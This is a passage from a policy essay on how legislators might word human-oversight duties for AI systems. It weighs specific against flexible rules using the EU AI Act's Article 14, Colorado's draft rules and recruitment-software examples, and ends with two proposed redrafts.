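Business groups do not consistently prefer either specific or flexible wording. Colorado's attorney general promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw complained in a letter that this came without a definition or examples, but also asked for a less prescriptive rule on human review. A firm can reasonably want freedom in how it complies and certainty about when it will be punished, but legislators can't fully provide both.

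Flexible wording also makes token oversight easier to defend, because a company can call almost any arrangement "appropriate". Ben Green made a broader criticism in a 2022 article on government algorithms, which *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes. Green argued that policies on human oversight assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Such policies then "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms". Instead of defending a faulty system, an agency can point to the official who checks its output, and that official may get the blame if somebody is harmed.

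Specific wording does not avoid this criticism. Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision could legitimise a bad system just as well as a requirement of "appropriate" oversight could. The AI Act partly addresses the problem, because a system must meet its requirements on data and accuracy even if a recruiter checks the output. Green proposes making institutions responsible. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review and approve the plan. Private recruitment software is unlikely to be put to a democratic vote, but legislators could still require evidence from a trial before it is sold. Without that requirement, Green's criticism also applies to Article 14, because experiments have repeatedly found that competent people follow biased recommendations.

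The last objection is that someone must eventually decide what a flexible phrase requires, and in the EU private standards bodies do much of this. Deciding whether recruiters may miss 20% or 30% of wrongful rejections partly means deciding how much protection applicants deserve, and engineers have no special authority to do that. Legislators could meet this objection by setting such limits themselves and asking the standards bodies only how to measure them. They seldom do, probably because they would have to openly accept some number of wrongful rejections.

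### Objections to specific wording

A specific rule can become outdated. If a legislator had required in 2022 that recruitment software show each candidate's score beside the CV, an agent that takes twelve steps and never produces a single score could not comply unless its provider invented one for display. Flexible norms also become outdated, because courts and companies attach them to the good practice of a particular time, and legislators can see this less easily than they can see that a fixed rule is old. In the British case of *Baker*, an average employer could rely until the late 1980s on a noise limit dating from 1972.

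Specific rules also encourage box-ticking. If a rule requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, both can do so in two seconds without looking at the photograph. One solution is to specify the result instead of the procedure. A rule could require overseers to catch at least 70% of planted errors in a yearly test and let the provider decide how to design the interface. This is as specific as a two-person rule but harder to satisfy without doing the work. A company would be tempted to plant easy errors, so somebody else would have to choose them.

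The most serious objection to a fixed rule is that it may require people to intervene where they do harm. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, which found that combinations of people and AI performed significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in tasks that involved making decisions and rose in tasks that involved creating things. Adding people made results worse than the AI's alone when the AI was better than the people, but the combination helped when it was not.

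Suppose software judges 90% of applications correctly, a recruiter judges 80% correctly, and together they manage 86%. The recruiter does better with the software than without it, but the two together do worse than the software alone. A rule that a person must always decide would then cause four more wrong decisions in every hundred. As AI improves, this will happen in more kinds of work, and a rule that helped when legislators wrote it could later become harmful.

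Oversight has purposes besides accuracy, though. A rejected applicant may want someone to hear her explanation and take responsibility for the answer. A recruiter can also notice a fault that appeared after the tests, when the 90% figure no longer holds. A legislator can keep these benefits by requiring that people have the power to intervene, without requiring them to use it in every case. The legislator can also write exceptions for interventions that increase danger, as EU machinery law does for emergency stops.

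### Mixed designs

Legislators can combine the two kinds of wording, most simply by setting an unqualified minimum and leaving the rest of the duty flexible. The AI Act's rule on keeping logs does this with its six-month minimum. The minimum protects people from the worst excuses for doing too little, but companies may treat it as the whole duty, so the law has to make clear that six months may be too short.

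Another technique is a duty to give reasons. A company may omit a measure but must explain why before anything goes wrong. This takes little work when the reasons are good, and it gives an inspector something to test. The duty is weak on its own, since a consultant can write a justification for omitting almost any measure. It works better if the law specifies which reasons count and requires evidence for them.

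Lists of factors help if the law gives the factors some weight, as Colorado's draft does through a presumption for severe harm. Ruling a factor out is even clearer. If the AI Act stated that a provider's finances are irrelevant to Article 14(4), it would settle a question that may otherwise take years of litigation.

A *safe harbour* protects firms that follow a specified course. The presumption of conformity is one example, though an authority can still rebut it. Colorado's August draft contains a milder safe harbour for checking the identity of people who request their data. A firm probably complies if it uses the same method as most similar businesses. This is convenient, but it would be a poor model for oversight because bad practices can be common across a whole industry.

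Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must also normally notify a firm of a violation that it can still correct, and can sue only if the firm has not corrected it within 60 days. This protection does not cover firms that break the law knowingly or repeatedly. A firm that honestly misreads "commercially reasonable" can therefore usually correct its mistake before being sued, though the rule may also tempt firms to wait for a notice before offering any reviews.

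The cure period also has an expiry date, 1 January 2030. The attorney general must report on enforcement actions and cure periods each January from 2028, but that duty expires on the same day, so legislators will have two reports to help them decide whether to renew the cure period. Setting a date does not guarantee a serious review. The EU reopened the AI Act in 2026 and left Article 14 unchanged. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), which considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators than a review date because the provision lapses if they do nothing, but it would be reckless to let a safety duty lapse by accident.

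### Two redrafts of Article 14(4)

The first redraft uses an unqualified minimum. A legislator might be tempted to require that people can overturn every output before it takes effect. That suits a CV ranker, but nobody can approve each movement of a surgical robot, so the minimum has to be narrower:

> The provider shall always enable overseers to (a) stop the system safely and (b) overturn, before it takes effect, any decision that denies a person work, education, credit or a public service. The provider shall also enable them to understand and monitor the system, interpret and override its other output, and resist automation bias, to an extent proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

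The provider of the overnight agent would know that it must hold rejections until a recruiter can look at them. The hospital could still hire its nurse tonight, since the minimum covers only refusals and sets no waiting period. But a customer who applies for a store card at a checkout might not get her refusal until somebody was on duty, which would annoy the shop and help very few customers. Under the redraft, the €400,000 display would also remain in the proportionate part.

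The second redraft deals with the display by requiring reasons and evidence, and by listing the factors that count:

> The provider shall enable overseers to exercise each ability listed below. It may leave out a measure that a technical standard recommends for such systems only if tests show that overseers perform as well without it, or that it would put people at greater risk. In assessing that risk, the provider shall consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it could affect and how quickly overseers must react. The provider shall record its reasons and evidence before the system goes on sale.

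The reference to a technical standard limits the measures a provider must test. Otherwise, the provider would have to test every feature a programmer could think of. The reference also returns part of the choice to the standards bodies. If a standard recommended the display, the company could replace it with written explanations only after a trial. If recruiters again caught 80% of planted errors with the display and 70% with the explanations, the company would have to build the display or stop selling the ranker, even if it had few customers.

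Legislators who found that too harsh could change "as well" to "nearly as well". The company and the authority would then disagree about whether 70% is nearly as good as 80%, but they would at least be arguing about a measured difference, which the present text does not guarantee.
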